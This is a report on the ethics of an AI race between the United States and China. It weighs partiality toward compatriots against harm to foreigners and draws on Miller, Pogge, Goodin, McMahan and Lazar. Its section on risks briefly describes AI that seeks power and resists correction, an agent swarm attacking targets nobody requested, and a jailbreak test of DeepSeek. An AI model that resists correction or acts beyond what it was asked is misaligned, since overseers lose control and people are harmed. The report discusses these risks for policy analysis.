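# Favouring Compatriots and Imposing Risk on Foreigners in an AI Race

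## What an AI race is and what it may do to other countries

An AI race is a competition in which states or firms speed up the development of artificial intelligence to get ahead of a rival. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. The usual prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, or the superintelligence that might follow it. A government enters such a race in the name of its own citizens, but if speed makes a catastrophe more likely, people in Brazil or Kenya could die too, though they had no say in the decision. Most people think that a state may do more for its own citizens than for outsiders, and many philosophers add that it may not harm outsiders to do so. Judging whether racing harms outsiders in this way requires knowing why governments want to win and how a race could hurt people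 elsewhere.

Writers disagree about whether a race needs a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that it does. They say an actor races when the main aim of its work on AI is to reach AGI before anyone else and so gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could take control over everyone else. They see no GDP race, because having the highest GDP gives a country no similar advantage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes the opposite view in *2028* (2026) and expects an ongoing contest for advantage with no final victory. The definition above covers both views, since a state can speed up to get ahead whether or not the contest ever ends.

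This report's definition of an AI race deliberately leaves out danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes it, defining "competitive dynamics" in AI as rapid development for advantage that increases the risk of unsafe releases. Races may well increase that risk, but the claim needs evidence.

It is disputed whether the superpowers are already racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think they were. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) found in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies have used the story of a Chinese challenge to ward off regulation since 2018. Still, a racing state is one that speeds up or backs AI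 development to gain or keep a lead, so a state can be racing even if its rival is not.

### The case for racing

A government owes its citizens security, and proponents of racing believe that advanced AI will soon determine which countries are secure. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House released in July, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said in the accompanying White House release that the country must win to remain the leading economic and military power.

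President Trump has said throughout 2026 that whoever leads in AI will win. In July he expected whoever was "number one" to win, and wanted some guard rails but as few as possible, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). By September he had posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprinted. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he rejected any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, but The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him conceding that it has "some bad elements".

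Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the reasoning behind such slogans from four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, because AI that can do most labour brings economic and technological superiority, and military superiority follows.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. The common fear is of an authoritarian state that uses it to rule the world for good.
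4. Some other actor is racing, or probably will.

If all four hold, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a state a score of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while its rival races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Many proponents also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research itself, which could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.

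In May 2026 Anthropic made the fullest recent case by a company for a democratic lead in AI. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to enforce their rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. In Xinjiang, it notes, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a vast scale. It adds that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a system like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and chains together software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to attack American infrastructure. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, largely through tighter controls on advanced chips. It says this would also improve safety, because a close rival puts pressure on firms to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Leopold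 Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, published on his site Situational Awareness in 2024, likewise argues that only a healthy lead leaves a margin for error.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now also wants the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up, without giving away the American lead (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he thinks that if American companies slowed by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects would move ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

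Arguments for an AI race often mix two justifications that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish. A state might race because winning is good for its own people, or because its victory would be better for the world. Anthropic mostly gives the second justification, writing of risks to humanity. Yet Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on the company's behalf, said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. Only the first justification needs compatriot partiality, the practice of giving the interests of fellow citizens more weight than those of foreigners. If an American lead were best for everybody, Washington could defend the race without favouring anyone, so the moral difficulty arises when racing is good for citizens and bad for others.

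The premises also have critics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how a marginal advantage on one model would turn into military domination. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI.

### Three routes to harm abroad

An AI race could endanger foreigners through misuse, war, and AI that escapes human control. Much of the worry rests on the premise that actors in a hurry give up some safety for advantage. Anthropic accepts this premise about close races, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, but they propose different remedies. Anthropic wants a lead large enough to allow more caution, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want states to cooperate instead of racing.

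The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey of expert opinion. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. The panel estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate fell to 10% or lower, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10%. So the experts seem to regard racing as one of the more tractable problems.

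In these figures, catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, but a loss of 100 billion dollars also qualified. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments commissioned, catalogues similar risks, which Saeri and colleagues say range from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

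An AI race can increase the risk of misuse by putting capable systems into more hands sooner and with weaker safeguards. In January 2026, Amodei warned of misuse "with casualties potentially in the millions or more", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Models with published weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) are a particular concern because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, and that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common jailbreaking technique to get round models' refusals. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference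 models.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in tighter controls on them, although a government body ran the test. The result shows only that a model will answer a harmful request, not that the answer would let anybody kill on a large scale. It also concerns the side that is behind in the race, so proponents of racing can take it as a reason to stay ahead. Opponents can reply that a state that speeds up gives its rival a reason to do the same.

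Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include the winner of an AI race among the possible misusers of AGI, alongside criminals and terrorists, because the winner might use it to dominate everyone else. A proponent of racing may answer that liberal democracies would be much less likely to abuse such power, but foreigners would have to trust that this is true.

Trump doubts AI safety warnings in general. NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change': Trump Rejects AI Safety Fears* reports that in September he compared them with earlier forecasts of climate catastrophe, which he considers alarmist, but promised to "be careful".

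Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could make war more likely. Faster development of military AI shortens the time leaders have to make decisions in a crisis, and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Military AI is also harder to assess than other weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and planes, but nobody can say with much precision how much an AI system adds to an army's strength, so two sides might both go to war expecting to win.

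The third mechanism is fear of the future. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has a reason to strike this year, especially if it believes AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers and so destroy its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a groundless fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack. They grant that AI might also reduce the danger by helping to monitor arms control agreements or by making fewer errors than human leaders do under stress.

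The evidence here is theory and analogy, since no war has yet tested it, but governments take the danger seriously. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that in November 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supports clear limits but told VOA that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting a war are still lacking. The two governments have also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, as Bessent explained in a speech covered in The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*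 (2026).

**Loss of control.** The third route requires no hostile person. Developers may build a system whose goals differ from theirs. Because power and resources help with almost any goal, a capable enough system might seek both and resist correction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower version, in which each AI does what its users want, but competition pushes people to hand AI one decision after another until humans no longer control society. A race makes either outcome more likely if it shortens testing or leads companies to let AI build its successors before anyone understands the results.

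AI insiders have become more pessimistic. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that America must win the AI war, Transformer reports. In November 2026, by then chief AI officer at Meta, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as intended) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% in a September post that RedState reproduced. Amodei points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, but he fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

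Saeri and colleagues cite a lower estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics of rapid change stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

Another objection is that the race is dangerous but slowing it would not help. Researchers learn how to control advanced AI partly by studying it, so a slower race might mean slower safety research. Amodei accepts that this was a good argument in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He thinks that it no longer holds, and that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

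Most of these figures describe the danger of AI as a whole, but the morality of racing depends on the difference that racing makes. None of the estimates measures how much risk one state adds by joining in, and even the Delphi panel's 16.6% is for competition in general.

### Which foreigners

"Foreigners" covers people in very different positions. The rival's leaders decide whether their state competes, and if anyone abroad poses a threat, they do. The rival's population does not make that decision. Anthropic directs its case against the Chinese Communist Party and says it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. In its view, they would be among the victims if the Party came to lead in AI. They would also be among the victims of a war or of an AI that no one could control.

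Bystander nations neither race nor threaten anyone but bear some of the race's risk. If the racers are the United States and China, roughly six billion people live in neither country. Kumari, writing from New Delhi, notes that bystanders may have to live within systems shaped largely by other countries' decisions. Xi has courted them, urging that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran reports, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. Some bystanders might also gain from a race, through cheaper technology or better medicine. Allies of a racing state fall between the groups, since they share the risk but may also share the protection.

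### An example with stipulated figures

To separate the moral problem from the factual disputes, suppose that a racing state has 350 million people in a world of 8.2 billion. Racing raises the chance that everyone dies by 1 percentage point. It also lowers, by 20 percentage points, the chance of a war that would kill a tenth of the state's citizens and no one else. These figures are hypothetical, not estimates of what the United States or China would gain or inflict.

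The expected number of deaths is the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A tenth of the country's 350 million citizens is 35 million, and 20% of that is 7 million, the expected number of citizens saved. One per cent of the world's population is 82 million, of whom 3.5 million are citizens and 78.5 million are foreigners.

| Effect of racing | Citizens (350 million) | Foreigners (7.85 billion) |
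|---|---|---|
| War averted | 7 million saved | none |
| Added chance that everyone dies | 3.5 million lost | 78.5 million lost |
| Balance | 3.5 million saved | 78.5 million lost |
| Change in each person's risk of death | 1 point lower | 1 point higher |

(The last row adds the two dangers together, which is close enough at these sizes.) Racing saves 3.5 million citizens on balance but causes a net loss of 75 million lives worldwide, so a government would race if it counted only its citizens but not if it counted everyone equally. For each citizen saved on balance, about 22 foreigners die in expectation.

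The example favours racing by assuming that it would prevent the war. If racing reduced the chance of war by only 10 percentage points, citizens would gain nothing on balance. But the example leaves out a benefit of racing, since a real war would kill people on the other side and preventing it would benefit some foreigners too. It also ignores any good AI might do and every harm short of death.

The 78.5 million is an average over possible futures. In each one, racing kills either all 7.85 billion foreigners, if the extra danger comes to pass, or none of them.

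## Favouring compatriots in giving aid and in doing harm

On those figures, a government could defend racing only by giving its own people far more weight than outsiders. So it matters why compatriots should have any extra weight, and whether they keep it when a government causes foreigners' deaths rather than failing to prevent them.

### Why fellow citizens might have a special claim

Most people think that parents may favour their own children, and most condemn favouring members of one's own race. In *The justification of national partiality*, Thomas Hurka (1997) asks which of the two national partiality resembles. His argument, which Rachelle Bascara (2016) summarises, starts from his love for his wife. He loves her partly for qualities that really are good, such as kindness and intelligence. He also loves her because of their shared history, in which they have done each other good and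 come through hardship together, so someone else with the same qualities could not take her place. Hurka thinks that fellow citizens can share a similar history. Bascara's example is the Philippines, where hundreds of thousands of people joined peaceful protests that drove two corrupt presidents from office.

Bascara doubts that compatriots are comparable to spouses, because spouses know each other and most citizens never meet. A rescuer who sees two strangers drowning doesn't know whether the Filipino one joined the protests, and having joined them would be an odd reason to save that person first. Bascara would toss a coin, and agrees with critics such as Paul Gomberg and Simon Keller that choosing the compatriot is like choosing the person of one's own race.

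David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, bases the case for favouring compatriots on the relationship between them. In his view, some attachments are valuable in their own right, and special duties are an essential part of them. Friendship is one example, and he thinks a nation can be another if it does not rest on injustice. He adds that a shared national identity helps people govern themselves democratically and support social justice.

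In *The Limits of National Partiality*, an essay from the same volume as Hurka's, Jeff McMahan doubts that what compatriots have in common could create duties between them. He cites experiments in which psychologists told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots on a screen. This alone made them favour other members, so warm feelings towards a group do not show that membership matters morally. He finds shared values more promising, but no nation is alone in holding its values, and they would at most make favouritism permissible. Two philosophers who both prize rational argument may favour each other, but if they had a duty to do so, either could escape it by ceasing to value rational argument.

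McMahan instead derives national duties from fair play and gratitude. Citizens gain from one another's cooperation and should do their share in return, and they owe something to the nation that gave them a language, a culture and working institutions. He considers this a weaker basis for partiality than family ties.

Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) explains the duties of states as a division of labour. If everyone on a crowded beach swam out to save one drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way and more people might drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty comes entirely from the general duty to save lives that everyone already had. In the same way, Goodin thinks, each state is responsible for a particular group of people because this is an efficient way for humanity to look after everybody.

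McMahan calls efficiency arguments a "grotesque caricature" of why parents have duties to their children. This objection seems weaker against an account of states, since few people would be shocked to hear that the Danish government looks after Danes because somebody has to and Denmark is best placed to do it. But Goodin's explanation makes the priority of compatriots rather fragile. If special duties get all their force from duties to everyone, they have to give way when the division of labour fails people, and Goodin concludes that in the present world it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

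Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person matters equally wherever they were born, can accept Goodin's account. They doubt that nationality counts for anything in itself. William Godwin, whom Goodin quotes, asked in 1793 what "magic" there was in the word "my". Gillian Brock makes a more detailed objection, described on the blog Practical Ethics. She thinks the usual arguments for favouring compatriots support concern for people well beyond the border. Gratitude is an example, since a factory worker in Bangladesh may have done more for an American shopper than a stranger in Ohio has.

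Bascara does accept one kind of national partiality. People in a poor country oppressed by an unjust global order may put their compatriots' economic welfare first, even if others are slightly worse off. This argument would give the United States no reason to favour its own citizens.

### From helping to harming

Even a government with good reasons to favour its citizens may not be able to use them to defend racing. Philosophers distinguish positive duties, which are duties to help or protect someone, from negative duties, which are duties not to harm someone. The argument for restricting national partiality to positive duties goes like this:

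1. Everyone has a duty not to kill or seriously injure innocent people, whatever their nationality.
2. Belonging to the same country gives people additional duties to help and protect one another.
3. Gaining a duty to help one person does not reduce what one already owes to others.
4. If the only way to help one person is to kill or seriously injure another, the duty not to harm comes first, even when a special tie has made the duty to help stronger.
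5. So a government may put its citizens first in giving help, but may not seriously harm innocent foreigners in order to help citizens.

The claim that new duties leave old ones unchanged is hard to deny. Foreigners are not part of the relationship between citizens and gain nothing from it. If two people could weaken their duties to a third by making promises to each other, then forming a club would make it more acceptable for its members to hurt strangers.

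The claim that the duty not to harm comes first is more open to doubt. Someone could agree that partiality never weakens the duty not to harm foreigners, yet think it strengthens the duty to protect compatriots so much that the second duty sometimes outweighs the first.

Thomas Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, is one of the main defenders of the restriction. He distinguishes "common nationalism", which gives priority to the survival and flourishing of one's own state and compatriots, from "lofty nationalism", which gives priority to the justice of one's own state and to wrongs that its members suffer. He argues that both priorities are limited in scope. He starts from an ordering of duties that puts the duty not to harm others unduly first, followed by duties to help, which run from one's closest relatives down to unrelated foreigners. Nationality therefore affects how much priority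 a person has in receiving help, but not the strength of their claim not to be harmed.

Lofty nationalism is the more relevant kind here because proponents of racing often say they want to prevent a wrong, the domination of their country by an authoritarian rival. In Pogge's ordering, protecting compatriots from wrongdoing by others is still a way of helping them, so it ranks below not harming outsiders.

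Pogge illustrates the error with a driver who takes greater drink-driving risks abroad because only foreigners are in danger. The driver does not mean to hurt anyone and may well get home without hitting anybody, so the example is closer to an AI race than cases of deliberate killing are. Pogge also applies the ordering to global poverty, which he regards as a harm that rich countries inflict on poor ones. Mathias Risse denies that the global order harms the poor.

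A person can accept the restriction without being a cosmopolitan. Miller defends national partiality, but he thinks a state may not violate the basic rights of foreigners even to secure large benefits for its own people. In his view, it may give its members' interests more weight only when it is distributing resources or protecting people from third parties.

In *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, which quotes the drink-driving passage, Uwe Steinhoff argues that Pogge is wrong about negative duties. Suppose you lose control of your car through no fault of your own and will certainly kill one of two children playing in the road, either a stranger or your daughter. Steinhoff doesn't think you have to be impartial between them, and it is hard to disagree with him.

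But the driver cannot avoid killing a child and decides only which one. Steinhoff accepts that where nobody has to die, a person who kills neither child is respecting both children's rights, and talk of impartiality adds nothing. A proponent of racing might say that a government is in the driver's position because its citizens will die in a war if it holds back. But the driver kills someone whichever way she steers, whereas a government that holds back does not kill its citizens, even if an enemy then does.

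Davis's *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* suggests another reason why partiality might not extend so far. Some relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in certain contexts or with respect to certain goods. For example, Davis has reasons to promote a colleague's interests at work, but none to break important promises to others to help him with his sporting ambitions. Davis thinks national partiality is also limited in scope, and that this answers an objection to applying it in war. If so, shared nationality might be a good reason to fund someone's school but no reason to favour them when deciding whom to expose to a catastrophe.

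### What a state may do to its citizens but not to foreigners

Goodin noticed that the law often requires a state to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming its own citizens. We would expect the opposite if sharing a country made every duty stronger. He uses customary international law and domestic public law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, and finds many things that a state may do only to its citizens.

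A state may tax its citizens on what they earn abroad and conscript them while they live there, but it may not do either to foreigners living abroad. It may also take a citizen's property for public use if it pays compensation. Britain could requisition a British ship in Dutch waters to supply its troops, but it could not take a Dutch ship in British waters, except in an extreme emergency.

Other cases involve physical damage. A state may dam a river that runs only through its own territory, at the expense of citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country. It may tolerate factory fumes that injure its own people, but not fumes that drift across the border. It may also cap what companies pay after an accident. When Goodin wrote, American law limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million. He points out that if the Fermi reactor near Detroit had suffered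 a partial meltdown like Chernobyl's and contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that special relationships simply magnify existing duties or add new ones, since either way compatriots should get more protection from harm as well as more help. Goodin considers whether a nation might work like a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Such a society may ask its members to suffer for the common good, while outsiders, who get no benefits, need not bear any of the burdens. This fits the rules fairly well, but Goodin rejects it as an account of nations because a mutual-benefit society would admit guest workers, who contribute a great deal, and expel people with severe congenital disabilities, whom nations rightly keep.

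His own account leads to a similar rule about harm. Each state is responsible for its own people and may ask them to make sacrifices for one another, but it acts wrongly, at least on the face of it, when it injures people in another state's care.

An AI race matches this pattern closely. In the example, racing leaves each citizen safer on balance, so the government could tell its citizens that protecting them requires the added risk of catastrophe. It could not say this to Kenyans, who would face the same added risk without the protection.

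Some of Goodin's cases are better evidence than others. A state can tax and conscript its citizens because it has authority over them, so those cases do not show how bad it is to harm foreigners. The river, the fumes and the reactor bear more directly on racing, because in each case a government does something dangerous, or lets a company do it, and the damage crosses a border. Someone might object that the law is too tolerant of pollution at home. That may be true, but it is a reason to protect citizens better, not to endanger foreigners.

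### Feeding a child and poisoning a well

The difference between aid and harm is easier to see in a family, where partiality is strongest. If a mother has enough food during a famine to keep only one child alive, hardly anyone would blame her for feeding her own child, even though the neighbour's child starves.

Now imagine that there is plenty of food, but raiders are coming to kill her child. She knows they will stop to drink at her neighbour's well, so she poisons it. The raiders drink from it and die, and so does the neighbour's child. As in the famine, she acts to save her child, and her child lives while the neighbour's child dies. Yet most people would think she had done something terrible.

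McMahan describes the common view that a parent may save her own child instead of two strangers' children if she cannot save all three, but that she may not deliberately kill an innocent child even if that is the only way to save two of her own, for example because both need organ transplants. The numbers do not explain the difference, because the forbidden act is the one that would save more children. He thinks partiality has its widest scope when people give benefits, such as an expensive present when the money would have done more good elsewhere. It still has considerable scope when they choose whom to save from harm, but becomes much more limited when they cause harm, especially as a means to something else.

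McMahan expects the restrictions to be tighter for nations, because compatriots have a weaker tie to one another than parent and child do. If a mother may not poison the well to benefit her own child, it is hard to see how a government could be justified in doing so to benefit millions of people who are mostly strangers to one another.

The two stories also differ in other ways that might partly explain why we judge them differently. The food belonged to the mother, whereas the well belonged to her neighbour, and she used the well as a weapon. Suppose instead that she puts down poison on her own land to kill the snakes that threaten her child, and knows that it will seep into the neighbour's well. She is not using anyone else's property, and the neighbour's child plays no part in her plan. Putting down the poison still seems wrong if she knows that the neighbour's child will die.

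This version is closer to an AI race, since no government would be trying to kill foreigners. It is also less clear-cut than McMahan's transplant case, in which the killer needs the victim's organs. But it assumes the death is certain. If the poison had only a one in a hundred chance of reaching the well, some people might hesitate to condemn her, because parents routinely impose small risks on others when they drive their children to school. How far that excuses racing depends on whether imposing a risk wrongs someone it never harms, and on how many people are exposed to it.

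### Lazar's case for killing to protect

The most serious challenge to the restriction comes from the ethics of war. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), Seth Lazar starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that a just army intentionally kills only people who are liable, meaning that they have lost their right not to be killed, for example by posing an unjust threat. If it takes very little to become liable, paying taxes or voting might be enough, and almost every adult in an aggressor state would be liable. If it takes more, many of the soldiers whom a defending army has to kill are not liable, because they are inept or contribute almost nothing to the war. Lazar prefers the higher standard, and concludes that any real war will violate the rights of many people. We must then either accept pacifism or find reasons weighty enough to justify those violations.

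Lazar argues that one such reason is the duty to protect the people closest to us. He calls such duties "associative" because they come from valuable relationships. He cites a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen, who said that, apart from wanting to get the job done, they were kept fighting mainly by solidarity with their group and thoughts of home and loved ones. He admits that these motives could be mere chauvinism, but asks whether they have some place in morality.

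McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, sets out the core of the argument:

1. A meteor is about to kill five innocent people. It is permissible to deflect it, even though it will then kill one innocent bystander.
2. It is permissible to save one person who is close to you, such as your own child, instead of five strangers.
3. So it is permissible to deflect a meteor away from your own child, even though it will then kill one innocent bystander.

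On this reasoning, saving five people has more moral weight than not killing one, and saving your own child has more weight than saving five strangers, so saving your child seems to have more weight than not killing one stranger. Lazar claims this only where one person dies for one person saved, and where the killer foresees the death but neither aims at it nor gains from it. Even this limited claim contradicts what he calls the orthodox view, that associative duties can never override serious duties not to harm.

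McMahan has doubts about the logic. Whether an act is permissible can depend on what else the agent could have done, so permissions cannot always be chained together. Killing might also raise considerations that are absent when someone is only choosing whom to save. But his main objection is that the meteor was already falling, whereas soldiers almost always create new dangers. Many people think that one may redirect an existing danger but not create a new one. If the only way to stop the meteor from killing five people were to set off a bomb that killed a bystander, McMahan thinks that setting it off would be wrong, and just as wrong if done to save one's own child.

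He also thinks that only the closest relationships could have this much force. Nobody may kill a bystander to save a neighbour. A soldier who shoots an enemy almost never knows that this will save his child. At most he knows that it may slightly lower the risk to his family.

*A Reply to McMahan* makes Lazar's central claim more modest. Some killings of innocent people are worse than others, depending on whether the killer intends the death, profits from it or acts recklessly, and on how vulnerable the victim is. Associative duties can justify only the less wrongful killings. Lazar includes some killings of soldiers who are not liable, but he regards killing noncombatants as one of the more wrongful kinds. Although soldiers rarely protect their own families, he sees an army as carrying out duties that all members of the community owe to their loved ones.

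Lazar has a good case against the claim that special ties can never affect whom one may kill, and Steinhoff's car example supports the same conclusion. But in both of their examples a danger already threatens someone, and the parent only redirects it. McMahan's bomb example is a better model for a policy that creates a new danger, and in that case Lazar's view has much less intuitive support.

His argument needs another step before it can apply to a nation, because the article discusses family, friends and comrades but leaves duties to compatriots as such for another occasion. An earlier abstract of the argument, in the Oxford Martin School's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2010), did include ties between co-citizens.

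### What the views imply for racing

To see how much depends on whether racing is harm, keep every figure in the earlier example but change where the danger comes from. The added 1-point chance that everyone dies now comes from a natural virus. The state can stop either the virus or the war, and it stops the war. Exactly as many citizens and foreigners die in expectation as when it raced, but this time the state has failed to help the foreigners. The views then lead to these conclusions about bystander nations:

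| View | If racing harms foreigners | If racing only leaves foreigners without help |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Wrong if it violates their basic rights, however much citizens gain | Citizens' interests may have more weight |
| Pogge | A foreigner's death counts as much as a citizen's | Some priority for citizens, within limits |
| Goodin | Wrong on the face of it, since foreigners are in another state's care | Acceptable only if foreigners have a capable protector |
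| McMahan | Wrong, and under tighter limits than those on a parent | Citizens may come first, though with less priority than one's own child |
| Lazar | Possibly acceptable if few foreigners die for each person saved | People may put those closest to them first, even against five strangers |

Racing is not automatically acceptable just because it is described as unequal aid. To justify stopping the war instead of the virus, the government would have to give one citizen more weight than 22 foreigners. In McMahan's example, a parent chooses her own child over two others, and in Lazar's, a parent does so over five. Compatriots are not as close to each other as a parent and child.

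When the danger is smaller, the distinction between harm and aid can decide whether a state may race. Suppose that racing raises the chance that everyone dies by only a tenth of a percentage point. In expectation, the state then saves 6.65 million citizens on balance, while 7.85 million foreigners die, about 1.2 for each citizen saved. If this is only unequal aid, a government that gave its citizens 1.5 times as much weight as foreigners could choose to protect its citizens. If it is harm, Miller, Pogge, Goodin and McMahan all have grounds to object, provided that imposing so small a risk on each foreigner counts as harming them. Some philosophers who object to harming people for a greater good make an exception when the good is large enough, but that exception would not apply here, because racing would still cause more deaths than it prevented.

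Racing creates a new danger, so McMahan's objection applies to it in full. This is true even at close to one death for each life saved, where Lazar's argument might seem to apply because his bystander is also innocent and a racing state, like the parent who deflects the meteor, would neither want the deaths nor gain from them. The original figures are also far outside the range of Lazar's argument. If it takes five lives saved to justify one killing, it takes about 110 to justify 22, so a single citizen would have to matter more than 110 strangers.

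Lazar accepts that soldiers on both sides of a war can sometimes be justified in fighting, because both have people to protect. Parents in Nairobi have the same duty to protect their children as parents in Chicago. If such duties could justify an American government in endangering Kenyans by racing, they might also justify Kenya in sabotaging American data centres, even if this put some Americans at risk.

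Goodin's position is stricter than it first appears, even if racing counts only as unequal aid. He lets each state look after its own people on the assumption that everyone has a competent protector somewhere. When a state cannot protect its people, all the other states become responsible for them, just as the whole staff of a hospital is responsible for a patient who has not been assigned a doctor. Kenya can police its streets, but it can do little about an American or Chinese AI system that escapes human control. Its people therefore have no capable protector against that danger, and the racing states, which could reduce it, can least claim that protecting them is someone else's job.

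It can be hard to decide whether an act harms people or fails to help them. Goodin met this problem in one of his own cases, a state's duty to give foreigners on its territory fair legal treatment. To say whether denying them this treatment would harm them or only withhold a benefit, he first needed to decide how well off they would have been if the state had left them alone.

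## Doing harm and allowing harm when the choice belongs to a state

A government in an AI race can build AI in its own laboratories, pay companies to build it, or leave the companies alone, and it seems more responsible for a catastrophe in some of these cases than in others. Many philosophers describe this as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A state that does the harm is subject to the strict limits that Miller and Pogge place on national partiality, while one that merely allows it has more freedom to put its citizens first.

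### Where the line falls

Much of the modern debate comes from two cases by Philippa Foot, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A judge can save five people from a rioting mob only by framing and killing an innocent man. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it into one man or let it run into five. Foot thought the judge must not kill the man but the driver may turn the trolley. She reasoned that the judge chooses between killing one person and allowing five to die, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill as few as possible.

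For Foot, an agent does harm by starting a sequence of events that ends in harm, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by removing something that would have stopped it, which she called enabling. This differs from the distinction between action and inaction, because an agent can do harm by inaction, as when an actor spoils a play by staying at home, and can allow harm by action, as when a donor rings his lawyer to cancel a payment and so lets a starving child die.

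Warren Quinn asked instead about the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. In his view, people usually kill by acting and let die by failing to act, but there are exceptions. In one example, a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but she lets it continue so that she can reach some drowning people and save them. Quinn thought that she kills the person on the track, because she intends the train to keep moving for her purposes. If she had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded someone else doing so, she would only be letting the person die.

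Fiona Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and asks when an agent's behaviour is part of the sequence and when it is only a background condition. Some facts, which she calls substantial, can be links in a chain. If Bob pushes a boulder down a hill and it crushes Victor, Bob's push is one of the links. If Ann could have blocked the boulder but didn't, her failure to block it is normally just a condition. Bob does harm because a complete chain of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to Victor's body. The absence of a barrier can also count as part of the chain if the barrier belongs to the victim. The book review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) objects that her account leaves out some clear cases of doing harm.

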